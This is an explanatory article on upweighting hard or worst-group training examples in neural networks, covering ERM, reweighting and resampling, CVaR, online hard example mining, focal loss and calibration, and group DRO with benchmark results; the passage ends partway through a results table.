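# Upweighting hard and worst-group examples when training neural networks

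## What does it mean to upweight hard or worst-group examples?

Upweighting gives some training examples more influence than others while a neural network learns. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), weights every example equally and adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training set. The loss measures how badly a prediction misses the recorded label. A network can have a very low average loss and still fail on rare or difficult examples, so upweighting shifts some of the training effort towards them.

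Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an example that researchers still use. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. They used ERM to train a standard image network to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average, but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. The background is an attribute spuriously correlated with the label, meaning that the correlation holds for most training examples but not in general.

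### The average loss

For n training examples, ERM minimises

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and ℓᵢ for the loss on example i. Training lowers L by small steps against its gradient, which is itself an average:

∇L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ).

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) shows that a fixed model's average loss on the training examples is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss in use, provided the examples are independent draws from the distribution on which it will be used. ERM therefore suits anyone who cares about the average loss and expects the mix of cases to stay the same.

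Suppose now that 1% of the data belongs to a rare group. Write R for the average loss on that group and C for the average loss on the common remainder. Then

L = 0.01 R + 0.99 C,

and the two gradients combine in the same proportions. If R and C are equal, the rare group supplies 1% of the objective. Its share grows when the network does badly on it, though slowly: with ten times the loss of the other examples, it still supplies only about 9%. A change of parameters that adds a full unit to R lowers the average all the same, provided it takes slightly more than 0.01 off C.

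The bird data fit this pattern almost exactly. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 (1.2%) show waterbirds on land. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports a better-tuned ERM network that also averaged 97.3% and correctly classified 72.6% of the waterbirds on land. The published averages weight each group by its share of the training set, so correcting all the network's remaining mistakes on that group would raise its average by about a third of a percentage point.

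### Weights, and two ways to apply them

An example weight wᵢ multiplies the loss of example i:

L_w(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

Setting every weight to 1 gives ERM. A common alternative is to weight each group by the inverse of its frequency. Each example in the 1% group then gets a weight of 100 and every other example gets about 1.01, so the two groups have equal total weight. In the bird data, this rule gives each waterbird on land a weight of about 86 and each landbird on land a weight of 1.4.

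Multiplying the loss by a weight is called reweighting. Resampling instead leaves the losses alone and draws the chosen examples more often. Both methods give the same expected gradient. Let f be a group's share of the data and a its target share. Under reweighting, a random draw comes from the group with probability f, and the group's examples have weight a/f, so the group's expected contribution to the gradient is f × (a/f) = a times its average gradient. Under resampling, a draw comes from the group with probability a and every example has weight 1, so the expected contribution is the same.

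However, the variance differs, as An, Ying and Zhu (2020) showed in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. In the variance, the group's squared gradient is multiplied by a²/f under reweighting and by a under resampling. For a group raised from 1% of the data (f) to one half (a), these coefficients are 25 and 0.5. Reweighted training draws from the rare group only about once in a hundred times, and then takes a step fifty times the ordinary size.

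An and colleagues showed how reweighting and resampling can differ on a toy problem with one parameter and two minima in the loss, the deeper one at +1 and the shallower at −1. The group with lower loss at +1 made up 60% of the population but 10% of the sample. With a learning rate of 0.5, a reweighted run that started at 1.1, near the better solution, could jump to the wrong minimum within a few steps. A resampled run that started at 2.0 stayed near +1. A real network has millions of parameters and may not behave this way, but researchers tend to use sampling. Sagawa and colleagues implemented their weighted baseline by drawing from each group with equal probability, and Liu and colleagues repeated the chosen examples in the training set.

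Resampling can also mean randomly discarding examples from the larger classes before training until all classes are the same size. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) calls this subsetting. Subsetting the four groups of the bird data instead of its classes would leave 224 of the 4,795 images.

### Single examples and named groups

Training can give extra weight to hard examples or to the worst group. A hard example is one on which the current model has a high loss, whatever the reason. The worst group is the one with the highest average loss, where a group is a named part of the data, usually one combination of label and attribute.

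The matching objectives look alike. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses:

CVaR = (1/αn) × (the sum of the αn largest losses).

For m groups with average losses L₁ to Lₘ, the worst-group objective is

max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ),

which is what group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises. The usual yardstick at test time is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

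CVaR can be computed from the losses alone, but the worst-group objective also requires group annotations, which record the group each example belongs to. These can be expensive to collect. In a dataset of online comments, for example, someone has to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. But the annotations also provide information about which failures matter.

If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, CVaR, the average loss on the hardest fraction α of examples, is an upper bound on the worst group's average loss. This is because no subset of that size or larger can have a higher average loss. Lowering CVaR therefore lowers the bound, but the bound may be far above the worst-group loss because the hardest examples seldom coincide with any one group. Liu and colleagues stopped training an ERM network early and collected the training images it misclassified.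 These included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but those birds made up only 19.1% of the collected images. A group with high average loss can also contain many easy examples. Their tuned network correctly classified nearly three quarters of the waterbirds on land at test time.

### Why an example is hard

An example may have a high loss because it is rare, intrinsically difficult, ambiguous, or mislabeled.

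Upweighting is best suited to examples that are hard because they are rare, but rare examples are not always hard. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks in which training and test data differ, includes a task of classifying buildings and land use from satellite images. Africa and Oceania supply far fewer training images than the other regions. On images from later years, an ERM network scored 59.1% in Oceania, the highest of any region, and 32.3% in Africa. *WILDS* hypothesizes that Oceania's infrastructure resembles that of regions with plenty of data. If so, a small group is hard when it also looks different from the rest of the data.

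Intrinsically difficult examples stay hard even when they are no longer rare in the training set. Another *WILDS* task is to find the heads of wheat plants in field photographs. Training only on European fields gave 53.2% accuracy at one photography session in Kansas and 17.9% at one in Arizona. Mixing images from the test sites into the training set raised accuracy to 73.5% for the Kansas session but only to 48.9% for the Arizona session, against an average of 63.3% over all sessions. The Arizona photographs have strong contrast, and leaves hide some of the heads.

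An ambiguous example has more than one defensible label, while a mislabelled one has a label that is plainly wrong. Wrong labels in a dataset are called label noise, and experimenters often create it artificially. The simplest kind, symmetric noise, flips every label with the same probability. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) found both ambiguous and mislabelled examples in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank puzzles. In a mislabelled puzzle, Jason, unlike Joel, falls deep into debt because one of them managed a fortune poorly, and the recorded answer is Joel when it should be Jason. In an ambiguous one, Aaron can hit the snooze button and Samuel cannot, and either could plausibly be the one who has to be at work at ten.

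They tracked the probability that a language model gave to each example's recorded label after every pass through the data, and called an example hard to learn if that probability stayed low throughout. To test whether such examples tend to be mislabelled, they flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels, choosing puzzles that the model had found easy, and trained again. The probabilities for the flipped puzzles fell. They then fitted a simple detector to this probability alone and ran it on the original data. Without looking at the recorded labels, they re-annotated 50 puzzles that it flagged and 50 that it didn't. Of the flagged puzzles, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%.

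So a third of the flagged puzzles had sound labels and were just hard. Such examples can be valuable. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained only on the hardest-to-learn third of WinoGrande, accuracy on a separately collected test set was 87.2%, compared with 86.0% after training on the full training set. But accuracy on WinoGrande's own validation set fell from 79.7% to 77.9%.

The loss alone does not distinguish these causes. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label, a probability of 0.05 produces a loss of 3.0 for a rare bird, a hidden wheat head, a disputed puzzle and a clerical error alike. It makes sense to give the rare bird more weight, but the wheat head may need better images, and the clerical error needs a corrected label or no weight at all. Every method that upweights by loss therefore relies on an assumption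 about which cause dominates in its data. This assumption matters even for methods that do not target noise. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) describes a method that uses a weak model's errors to guide a stronger one, and the examples that the weak model got confidently wrong fell in the hard-to-learn region, where mislabelled examples gather.

Using named groups gives partial protection against odd examples, since a few of them cannot dominate the average of a large group, but they can still distort the average of a small one. Because the label helps to define the group, a wrong label also puts an example in the wrong group. If 1% of the 3,498 landbirds on land were mislabeled as waterbirds, about 35 landbirds would be grouped with the 56 real waterbirds on land and given the same large weight.

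### The four standard benchmarks

Most work on worst-group accuracy uses the same four datasets, and Hill and colleagues still used them in 2025. The counts below come from Sagawa and colleagues, *WILDS*, and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021).

| Benchmark | Label | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
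| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or not blond | male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither | negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word |
| CivilComments | toxic or not toxic | mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no identity mentioned (four-group version) |

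Waterbirds is the artificial bird dataset described above. Its other groups are 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 3,498 landbirds on land. (Idrissi and colleagues print these counts with the labels exchanged.) Hill and colleagues note that some of the dataset's labels are wrong. Its validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, which makes accuracy on the small groups easier to measure. The even split also makes tuning easier than in practice, where a validation set usually has the same skew as the training set.

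CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. In its training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs. Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs with a negation word such as "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence and 30% of the pairs without one. Entailments with negation are the smallest group, but the tuned ERM network of Liu and colleagues did worst on neutral pairs with negation, getting 67.9% of them right compared with 80.4% of the entailments with negation.

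CivilComments exists in two versions, and their scores are not comparable. One groups comments by toxicity label and by whether they mention any listed identity, which gives four groups. The *WILDS* version treats eight identities separately, which gives sixteen overlapping groups. The smallest group in its test set is the 520 toxic comments that mention less common religions. On this version, ERM's accuracy was 92.2% on average and 56.0% in the worst group. Annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities, which could explain some of that gap.

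Worst-group accuracy for the ERM baseline on Waterbirds varies widely between papers. Sagawa and colleagues trained with standard settings until the network fitted every training image, and got 60.0%. Liu and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set and got 72.6%. Idrissi and colleagues used the same criterion to choose from 50 random combinations of settings and got 85.5%, with the same kind of network and no upweighting. The size of any reported gain over ERM therefore depends heavily on how much the baseline was tuned.

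## How do hard example mining and focal loss work in object detection?

Object detection means finding every object of certain kinds in an image and drawing a box around each one. Most detectors do this by classifying many candidate boxes as a car, a dog, some other listed object or background. Nearly all of the boxes hold only background. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, put the imbalance at up to 100,000 background examples for every object in detectors that slide a window across the whole image. In detectors that first pick out promising regions, it can still be 70 to one. By comparison, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set.

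Most of the background is also very easy to classify. A network learns early in training that a patch of sky looks nothing like a bus. But some background boxes resemble objects and cause false alarms. Detection researchers call these hard negatives, a term that retrieval researchers also use for non-matching items that a model scores as similar to the query. A detector therefore has two kinds of rare example to learn from, the objects and the backgrounds that look like them.

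The usual score for a detector is average precision (AP), which Agarwal, Ogier du Terrail and Jurie (2019) describe in *Recent Advances in Object Detection*. Evaluators rank a detector's boxes for one class by confidence, then go down the list recording the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of objects found so far). AP is the mean precision over a set of recall levels, and the overall score is the mean AP over classes. On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 classes, a box is correct if its intersection over union with a true box (the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together) exceeds 0.5. A second box on the same object counts as an error. COCO, a harder benchmark with 80 classes, averages the score over ten intersection-over-union thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

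### From bootstrapping to online mining

Shrivastava and colleagues trace hard example mining back to Sung and Poggio, who used it to train face detectors in the mid-1990s and called it bootstrapping. The detector first trains on all the object examples and a small random set of backgrounds. It then runs on more images, and its false alarms become new background examples in the training set. Training resumes on the larger set, and the cycle repeats.

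Bootstrapping became standard in detection. Felzenszwalb and colleagues later proved that, for support vector machines, a form of it reaches the same solution as training on the whole dataset. A support vector machine has zero loss on any example it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, so leaving out such examples does not change the solution. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero. The version of bootstrapping for other models has no such proof, and researchers usually ran it for a single round.

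Deep networks were a poor fit for this cycle because they learn through hundreds of thousands of small steps, and pausing between steps to search for false alarms would slow training badly. Fast R-CNN, a leading detector of the time, used fixed rules instead. Each step took 128 regions from two images, and a quarter of these had to be objects. The backgrounds came only from regions whose overlap with an object was between 0.1 and 0.5, on the guess that near misses are hard. Changing the one-quarter rule lowered AP by about 3 points. The overlap rule ignored any hard background that was far from an object.

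Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that two images already contain about 4,000 candidate regions, which is enough to mine from without pausing. Their algorithm, online hard example mining (OHEM), changes what happens within each training step:

1. The convolutional layers process each image once and produce a feature map that all its regions share.
2. A read-only copy of the classifying layers computes the loss of every region. This loss covers both the label and the position of the box.
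3. The algorithm sorts the regions by loss. It keeps the region with the highest loss, deletes every lower-loss region whose intersection over union with it exceeds 0.7, and moves on to the next survivor.
4. It selects the 64 highest-loss survivors from each image, or 128 in all.
5. Only these 128 pass through the ordinary copy of the classifying layers, and only they contribute to the gradient.

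Overlapping regions tend to have similar losses, so without the third step, near-duplicate regions from a single mistake could fill the batch.

At every step, OHEM gives 128 newly chosen regions a weight of 1 and the other 3,900 or so a weight of 0. Apart from removing duplicates, this is close to minimising CVaR over the hardest 3% or so of regions. OHEM needs no fixed ratio of objects to background, because if training neglects one class, that class's loss rises until its regions enter the batch again.

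### What online mining gained

The table shows AP for Fast R-CNN with its original sampling rules and with OHEM. The network, VGG16, is the same throughout.

| Benchmark | Original rules | OHEM |
|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | 67.2 | 69.9 |
| VOC 2007, with extra training images | 70.0 | 74.6 |
| VOC 2012 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| VOC 2012, with extra training images | 68.4 | 71.9 |
| COCO, ten overlap thresholds | 19.7 | 22.6 |
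| COCO, overlap threshold of 0.5 | 35.9 | 42.5 |

Shrivastava and colleagues trained only the first baseline themselves. The others come from the original Fast R-CNN paper and the COCO leaderboard, so differences in training schedule may account for a little of the gain. On VOC 2007, retraining the baseline raised its score by 0.3 points.

The gains on VOC 2007 went mostly to the classes where the baseline scored lowest. Its four lowest scores were for potted plants, bottles, chairs and boats, and these classes gained between 5.0 and 8.7 points, compared with 2.7 for the average class. Potted plants, the lowest-scoring class, rose from 33.4 to 39.9. Scores fell for two classes, aeroplanes by 3.4 points and sofas by 2.5. OHEM does not consider which classes are doing badly, and Shrivastava and colleagues left open why some classes benefit more than others.

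In tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, training a detector on more regions per step helped, but less than selecting the hard ones with OHEM. They tested this because mining might be unnecessary. Easy regions have small losses and gradients, so training on every region should concentrate on the hard ones anyway. They used 2,048 regions per step, which is nearly every region when each step uses one image, and raised the learning rate to suit. The network scored 67.5 with one image per step and 68.7 with two, compared with 69.7 and 69.9 for OHEM.

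They also measured the average loss over all the training regions, including easy ones, every 20,000 steps. OHEM reached the lowest value of any scheme. Concentrating on the hardest regions therefore reduced even the unweighted average that ERM is meant to minimise, which suggests that the usual sampling minimised it slowly. However, each training step with OHEM took 1.00 seconds instead of 0.57 and needed 2.3 gigabytes more memory.

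### Focal loss

Fast R-CNN is a two-stage detector. Its first stage proposes one or two thousand regions per image, which removes most of the easy background before classification. A one-stage detector skips the proposals and classifies about 100,000 boxes at fixed positions, sizes and shapes. This is simpler and faster, but one-stage detectors were less accurate. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) attributed the accuracy gap to class imbalance and proposed changing the loss function to fix it.

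Let p_t be the probability that the network gives to a box's recorded label. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_t. Lin and colleagues multiply it by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the recorded label:

FL(p_t) = −(1 − p_t)^γ log p_t.

With γ = 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the setting Lin and colleagues recommend, focal loss divides the loss of a box at p_t = 0.9 by 100, but that of a box at p_t = 0.5 or below by at most 4. Focal loss therefore makes hard examples matter more without ever raising their loss, because it shrinks the loss of easy examples much more. Lin and colleagues divide the total loss by the number of boxes that match an object, because dividing by all 100,000 boxes would make it very small.

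The factor (1 − p_t)^γ is not quite the weight that an example has in training, because it changes along with the network's output. The true weight comes from the gradient. Let x be the network's raw score for the recorded label, so that p_t = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and dp_t/dx = p_t(1 − p_t). For cross-entropy,

dCE/dx = −(1/p_t) × p_t(1 − p_t) = −(1 − p_t).

For focal loss, the product rule gives

dFL/dp_t = γ(1 − p_t)^(γ−1) log p_t − (1 − p_t)^γ / p_t,

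and multiplying by p_t(1 − p_t) gives

dFL/dx = (1 − p_t)^γ (γ p_t log p_t + p_t − 1).

The ratio of the two gradients is the effective example weight:

g(p_t) = (1 − p_t)^γ − γ p_t (1 − p_t)^(γ−1) log p_t.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) derive the ratio of the focal-loss gradient to the cross-entropy gradient and note that it exceeds 1 when p_t is low. For γ = 2, the ratio is about 0.0003 at p_t = 0.99. As p_t decreases, the ratio passes 1 near p_t = 0.3, peaks at about 1.22 near p_t = 0.11, and then falls back towards 1. Compared with cross-entropy, focal loss therefore gives a badly misclassified box a slightly smaller loss but a slightly larger gradient.

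### Counting the boxes

Suppose an image has 100,000 easy background boxes at p_t = 0.99, 100 hard boxes at p_t = 0.1, and one box containing a dog that the annotators missed. That last box is labeled background, but the network gives a dog 99% probability, so p_t = 0.01. The table sums the losses and the sizes of the gradients with respect to each box's score, for γ = 2.

| Boxes | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Cross-entropy gradient | Focal loss gradient |
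|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 easy | 1,005 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 100 hard | 230 | 187 | 90 | 110 |
| 1 mislabelled | 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.99 | 1.06 |

Each easy box has a cross-entropy of only 0.01, but there are so many that together they contribute more than four times as much to the loss as the hard boxes, and eleven times as much to the gradient. This is why training on all regions did not have the same effect as hard example mining. Under focal loss, nearly all of the loss and gradient comes from the 100 hard boxes.

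However, the mislabelled box keeps 98% of its loss. Its share of the total loss rises from 0.4% to 2.4%, and it now contributes as much as 4.5 million easy boxes, up from about 460. A robust loss, such as the Huber loss, reduces the influence of examples with large errors in case they are outliers. Lin and colleagues wrote that focal loss "performs the *opposite* role of a robust loss". Focal loss suits data in which high-loss boxes are mostly informative. Lin and colleagues did not vary the amount of label noise in their ablations, but later experiments on other tasks have.

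In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that the training set for one of their detectors contained many unannotated objects that a trained model could detect reliably. They added such a model's confident detections as new labels wherever no existing box matched. Training on the expanded labels raised AP from 28.8 to 29.9 on LVIS, a benchmark with a large vocabulary of objects. They think the gain comes from better and more varied training data. Before the correction, each of those objects could have produced a high-loss background box like those in the table.

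### The ablations

Lin and colleagues tested their loss in RetinaNet, a one-stage detector they designed for the purpose. Their first training run, with plain cross-entropy and standard initialisation, diverged. A new classifier gives each box a probability of about 0.5 of holding an object, so 100,000 background boxes contribute about 69,000 units of loss. The team changed the initialisation to lower this probability to 0.01, which puts each background box at p_t = 0.99 and reduces the total to the 1,005 units in the table. With this change alone, cross-entropy reached 30.2 AP on COCO.

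They next tried weighting the classes, multiplying the loss by α for object boxes and by 1 − α for background boxes. The best setting, α = 0.75, gave 31.1. At an imbalance of 1,000 to one, the inverse-frequency rule would put α near 0.999, which gave 25.1, worse than no weighting. This is probably because a class weight reduces the loss by the same factor for every background box, whether it looks like an object or shows only sky.

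Focal loss added another 2.9 points of AP. With the best α for each γ, AP rose from 31.1 at γ = 0 to 32.9 at 0.5, 33.7 at 1 and 34.0 at 2, then fell to 32.2 at 5. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that training fails at high γ because, from about γ = 7, the effective weight is close to zero even at p_t = 0.5, so learning can stall before the network is confident in the correct class.

The best α at γ = 2 was 0.25, which gives an object box a third of the weight of a background box. With plain cross-entropy, the same α had cut AP to 10.8. Focal loss removes most of the easy background's contribution to the loss, so object boxes no longer need extra weight to offset it. Using α = 0.5, which weights the two classes equally, lowered AP by only 0.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from separating easy boxes from hard ones, and little from balancing the classes.

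To see where the loss came from, Lin and colleagues computed focal loss for a trained detector on about 10 million background boxes and 100,000 object boxes. The hardest fifth of the object boxes accounted for roughly half of the object loss, and this barely changed with γ. At γ = 2, a small fraction of the background boxes accounted for the vast majority of the background loss. In this setting, focal loss mainly focuses training on hard background boxes, as hard negative mining does, but without discarding any boxes.

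They also compared focal loss with OHEM in the same detector, using a larger network. Focal loss scored 36.0, while OHEM's best score was 32.8, with batches of 128 boxes and a stricter rule for removing duplicates. With batches of 512, OHEM scored 27.6. A variant of OHEM that enforced one object for every three backgrounds scored up to 31.1. OHEM was at some disadvantage because its inventors designed it for two-stage detectors, where the first stage removes most of the easy boxes. But the comparison included a search over OHEM's settings, and Girshick is an author of both papers.

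The exact formula matters little. Lin and colleagues tried an alternative that steepens the cross-entropy curve and can also shift it:

FL\*(x) = −log σ(γx + β) / γ,

where σ is the function that turns a score into a probability. It scored 33.8 and 33.9 at two settings, compared with 34.0 for focal loss. They expect any loss that shrinks the contribution of well-classified examples in a similar way to work equally well. Cutting it off altogether did not work: with a hinge loss, which is exactly zero above a certain p_t, training was unstable and gave no meaningful results.

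The final RetinaNet scored 39.1 on COCO's test set, against 33.2 for the best earlier one-stage detector in the paper's comparison and 36.8 for the best two-stage detector. The systems also differ in network design and training time, so the ablations are better evidence about the loss itself.

### Focal loss and calibration

Focal loss also changes how confident a network is. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Networks trained with cross-entropy tend to be overconfident, because they can keep lowering the loss by pushing probabilities towards 1 long after they classify the training examples correctly. With focal loss, pushing these probabilities higher lowers the loss very little.

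Mukhoti and colleagues compared the two losses on image and document classification. The table gives their results for focal loss with γ = 3. The first three rows are image datasets, all using ResNet-50, and the last two are text datasets.

| Dataset | Calibration error, cross-entropy | Calibration error, focal loss | Test error, cross-entropy | Test error, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.35% | 1.48% | 4.95% | 5.25% |
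| CIFAR-100 | 17.52% | 5.13% | 23.30% | 22.75% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 15.32% | 1.87% | 49.81% | 49.69% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 17.92% | 8.67% | 26.68% | 29.26% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 7.37% | 16.05% | 12.85% | 12.19% |

Focal loss greatly improved calibration on images, with almost no drop in accuracy. A common remedy for miscalibration, temperature scaling, divides the network's scores by a constant after training. The gap narrowed with temperature scaling, but focal loss still did better on CIFAR-100 (1.97% compared with 3.42%) and Tiny-ImageNet (1.87% compared with 5.48%).

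On the sentiment data, focal loss more than doubled the calibration error. The best constant for that data was 0.5, which doubles the network's scores, so the network had been underconfident. *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) treats underconfidence as a general concern with focal loss and modifies the formula to counter it.

Focal loss favours underconfident predictions because it is not a proper loss, meaning that the prediction that minimises it need not be the true probability. Suppose 90 of every 100 boxes that look a certain way hold a dog. The best prediction for such a box is 0.90 under cross-entropy, but about 0.69 under focal loss with γ = 2. This bias can offset the overconfidence of a network that has fitted its training labels too closely, but it does harm if the network is not overconfident. It hardly affects detection benchmarks, because a box with a higher true probability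 still gets a higher score and AP depends only on the ranking. A detector's scores should therefore be checked before they are used as probabilities.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Many recent detectors belong to the DETR family. They use a transformer to make a fixed number of predictions per image, often 300, and match each real object to one prediction. The rest count as background. Focal loss is still common in these detectors, although the imbalance is far milder than in RetinaNet. With 300 predictions, an image with ten objects leaves 290 unmatched. *Better Matching, Less Forgetting* (2026) applies focal loss to both matched and unmatched predictions. *RiO-DETR* (2026), a real-time detector for rotated boxes, uses it both to match predictions with objects and to train the network. *Fear of Memorizing Objects* (2026), whose detector looks for the object described by a given 3D model,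 uses it to learn which predictions match that object.

The use of focal loss in these detectors doesn't prove that it is still necessary, since two of the three took their training objective from an earlier model, Deformable DETR, possibly without retesting it. *DINOv3* (2025) comes closer to a test. Its detector, built on a large pretrained image model, trained with focal loss for 26 passes over Objects365, a dataset of 2.5 million images, and then with a loss called IA-BCE for the last 12 passes, on COCO. IA-BCE mixes information about the class and the box. It improved results in the final phase but not in the earlier one, and the researchers suggest that it works best once the boxes are already fairly accurate. The detector reached 65.6 AP, or 66.1 when it combined predictions from several image sizes.

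IA-BCE is one of several losses that tie the classification score to box quality. An early example, *VarifocalNet* (2020), keeps the focal factor for background boxes but does not shrink the loss of object boxes in the same way. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that γ made little difference among object boxes. *Align-DETR* (2023) describes its loss as a "soft" variant of focal loss that can replace focal loss in any DETR-type detector. In *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (2025), Huang, Hou and colleagues train the classifier with another loss, Matchability-Aware Loss, and reach 57.8 AP with a 50-million-parameter model.

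Distribution Focal Loss, despite its name, concerns the position of a box's sides, which the network predicts as a distribution over about 16 possible distances. Jocher and colleagues removed it from YOLO26, the latest in a widely used series of real-time detectors, which made the detector smaller and improved its handling of large objects. This result is not evidence for or against weighting hard examples.

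YOLO26 also changes how training handles some small objects that upweighting cannot help. The detector learns to find an object from the grid points inside its box. The finest grid has a spacing of 8 pixels, so a smaller object may contain no grid point. It then adds no term of its own to the loss, so there is nothing to upweight. Jocher and colleagues treat any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when choosing grid points, and keep the true box for everything else. On an earlier YOLO model, this raised AP on small objects from 29.0 to 29.6 and overall AP from 46.6 to 46.8.

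## How does group DRO train for the worst group, and when does it fail?

Group DRO shifts weight towards whichever predefined group currently has the highest average loss, whereas online hard example mining and focal loss set weights from the losses of individual examples. On the Waterbirds dataset, for example, group DRO gives more weight to waterbirds on land while their average loss is the highest. Earlier researchers had proposed the method for handling changes in labels and data sources. When Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large image and language networks, it often made little difference until they stopped the networks from fitting the training set perfectly.

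### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Group DRO protects against a change in the mix of groups. Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g, and let q_g be that group's share of some future population, where the shares are non-negative and add up to 1. The aim is to find the parameters that do best under the worst possible mix:

min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ).

For any given θ, the sum is a weighted average of the group losses, and an average cannot exceed its largest term:

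Σ_g q_g L_g ≤ (max_g L_g) × Σ_g q_g = max_g L_g.

The loss on a mix of groups is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. With group losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, an even mix has a loss of 0.73, while a mix made up entirely of the third group has a loss of 1.5. Minimising the highest group loss therefore limits the loss on every mix of the groups, including mixes very unlike the training data.

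The guarantee covers only those mixes. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) makes this point when it contrasts group DRO with a method for a wider set of distributions. If the waterbirds on land in deployment belong to new species, the group has changed, and a low loss on the old group gives little assurance of a low loss on the new one.

### The online algorithm

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) outlines a simplified version of the algorithm: compute the loss of every group, take a gradient step on the worst one, and repeat. An earlier algorithm did choose the worst group afresh at every step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They change the weights gradually instead. Each step of their algorithm goes as follows:

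1. Pick a group g uniformly at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the example's loss ℓ and multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the network by θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ, where η_θ is the learning rate.

Group DRO updates the group weights by gradient ascent on the objective and the network by gradient descent. The weight update is easiest to follow in a full-batch version, which updates every group at once from its average loss. If two groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 0.2 and 1.5, a step size of 0.01 multiplies their weights by exp(0.002) and exp(0.015) at each step. After t steps, the ratio of the harder group's weight to the easier group's is exp(0.013t). At 100 steps this is exp(1.3) = 3.67, so the harder group holds 3.67/4.67,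 or about 79%, of the weight. It holds 93% after 200 steps and 99.8% after 500. The single-example version updates each of the two groups only half the time, so it needs about twice as many steps to reach the same weights.

In real training the harder group's loss should fall as its weight rises. The weights stop moving when the losses are equal, but they need not be equal themselves, because each weight reflects the sum of the group's past losses:

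q_g after T steps ∝ exp(η_q × the sum of L_g over those steps).

A group that was hard early in training therefore keeps its extra weight until the other groups have had higher losses for long enough to cancel it.

Group DRO's running time is within 5% of ordinary training for the same number of passes over the data. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound on the expected gap between its worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. It also grows at least in proportion to the number of groups, so going from 4 groups to 64 would multiply the steps needed to guarantee the same gap by at least 256. This is a worst case, though, and they trained a network on 64 groups with fair success.

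Neural network losses are not convex, so the proof does not apply to them. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) study the simplest non-convex case, a single neuron, with arbitrary errors in the labels. They prove that, under some conditions on the inputs, their algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best neuron's worst-group loss. No polynomial-time algorithm can bring that factor down to 1 in their setting, even with only one group.

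### The original experiments

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They used three kinds of training:

- Standard training ran until the networks fitted nearly every training example. This took up to 300 passes over the data on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI.
- Strong L2 training added a large penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, which keeps a network from fitting every example. The penalty's coefficient was 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, compared with the usual 0.0001.
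- Early stopping ended training after one pass on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Benchmark | ERM, training set | Group DRO, training set | ERM, test set | Group DRO, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
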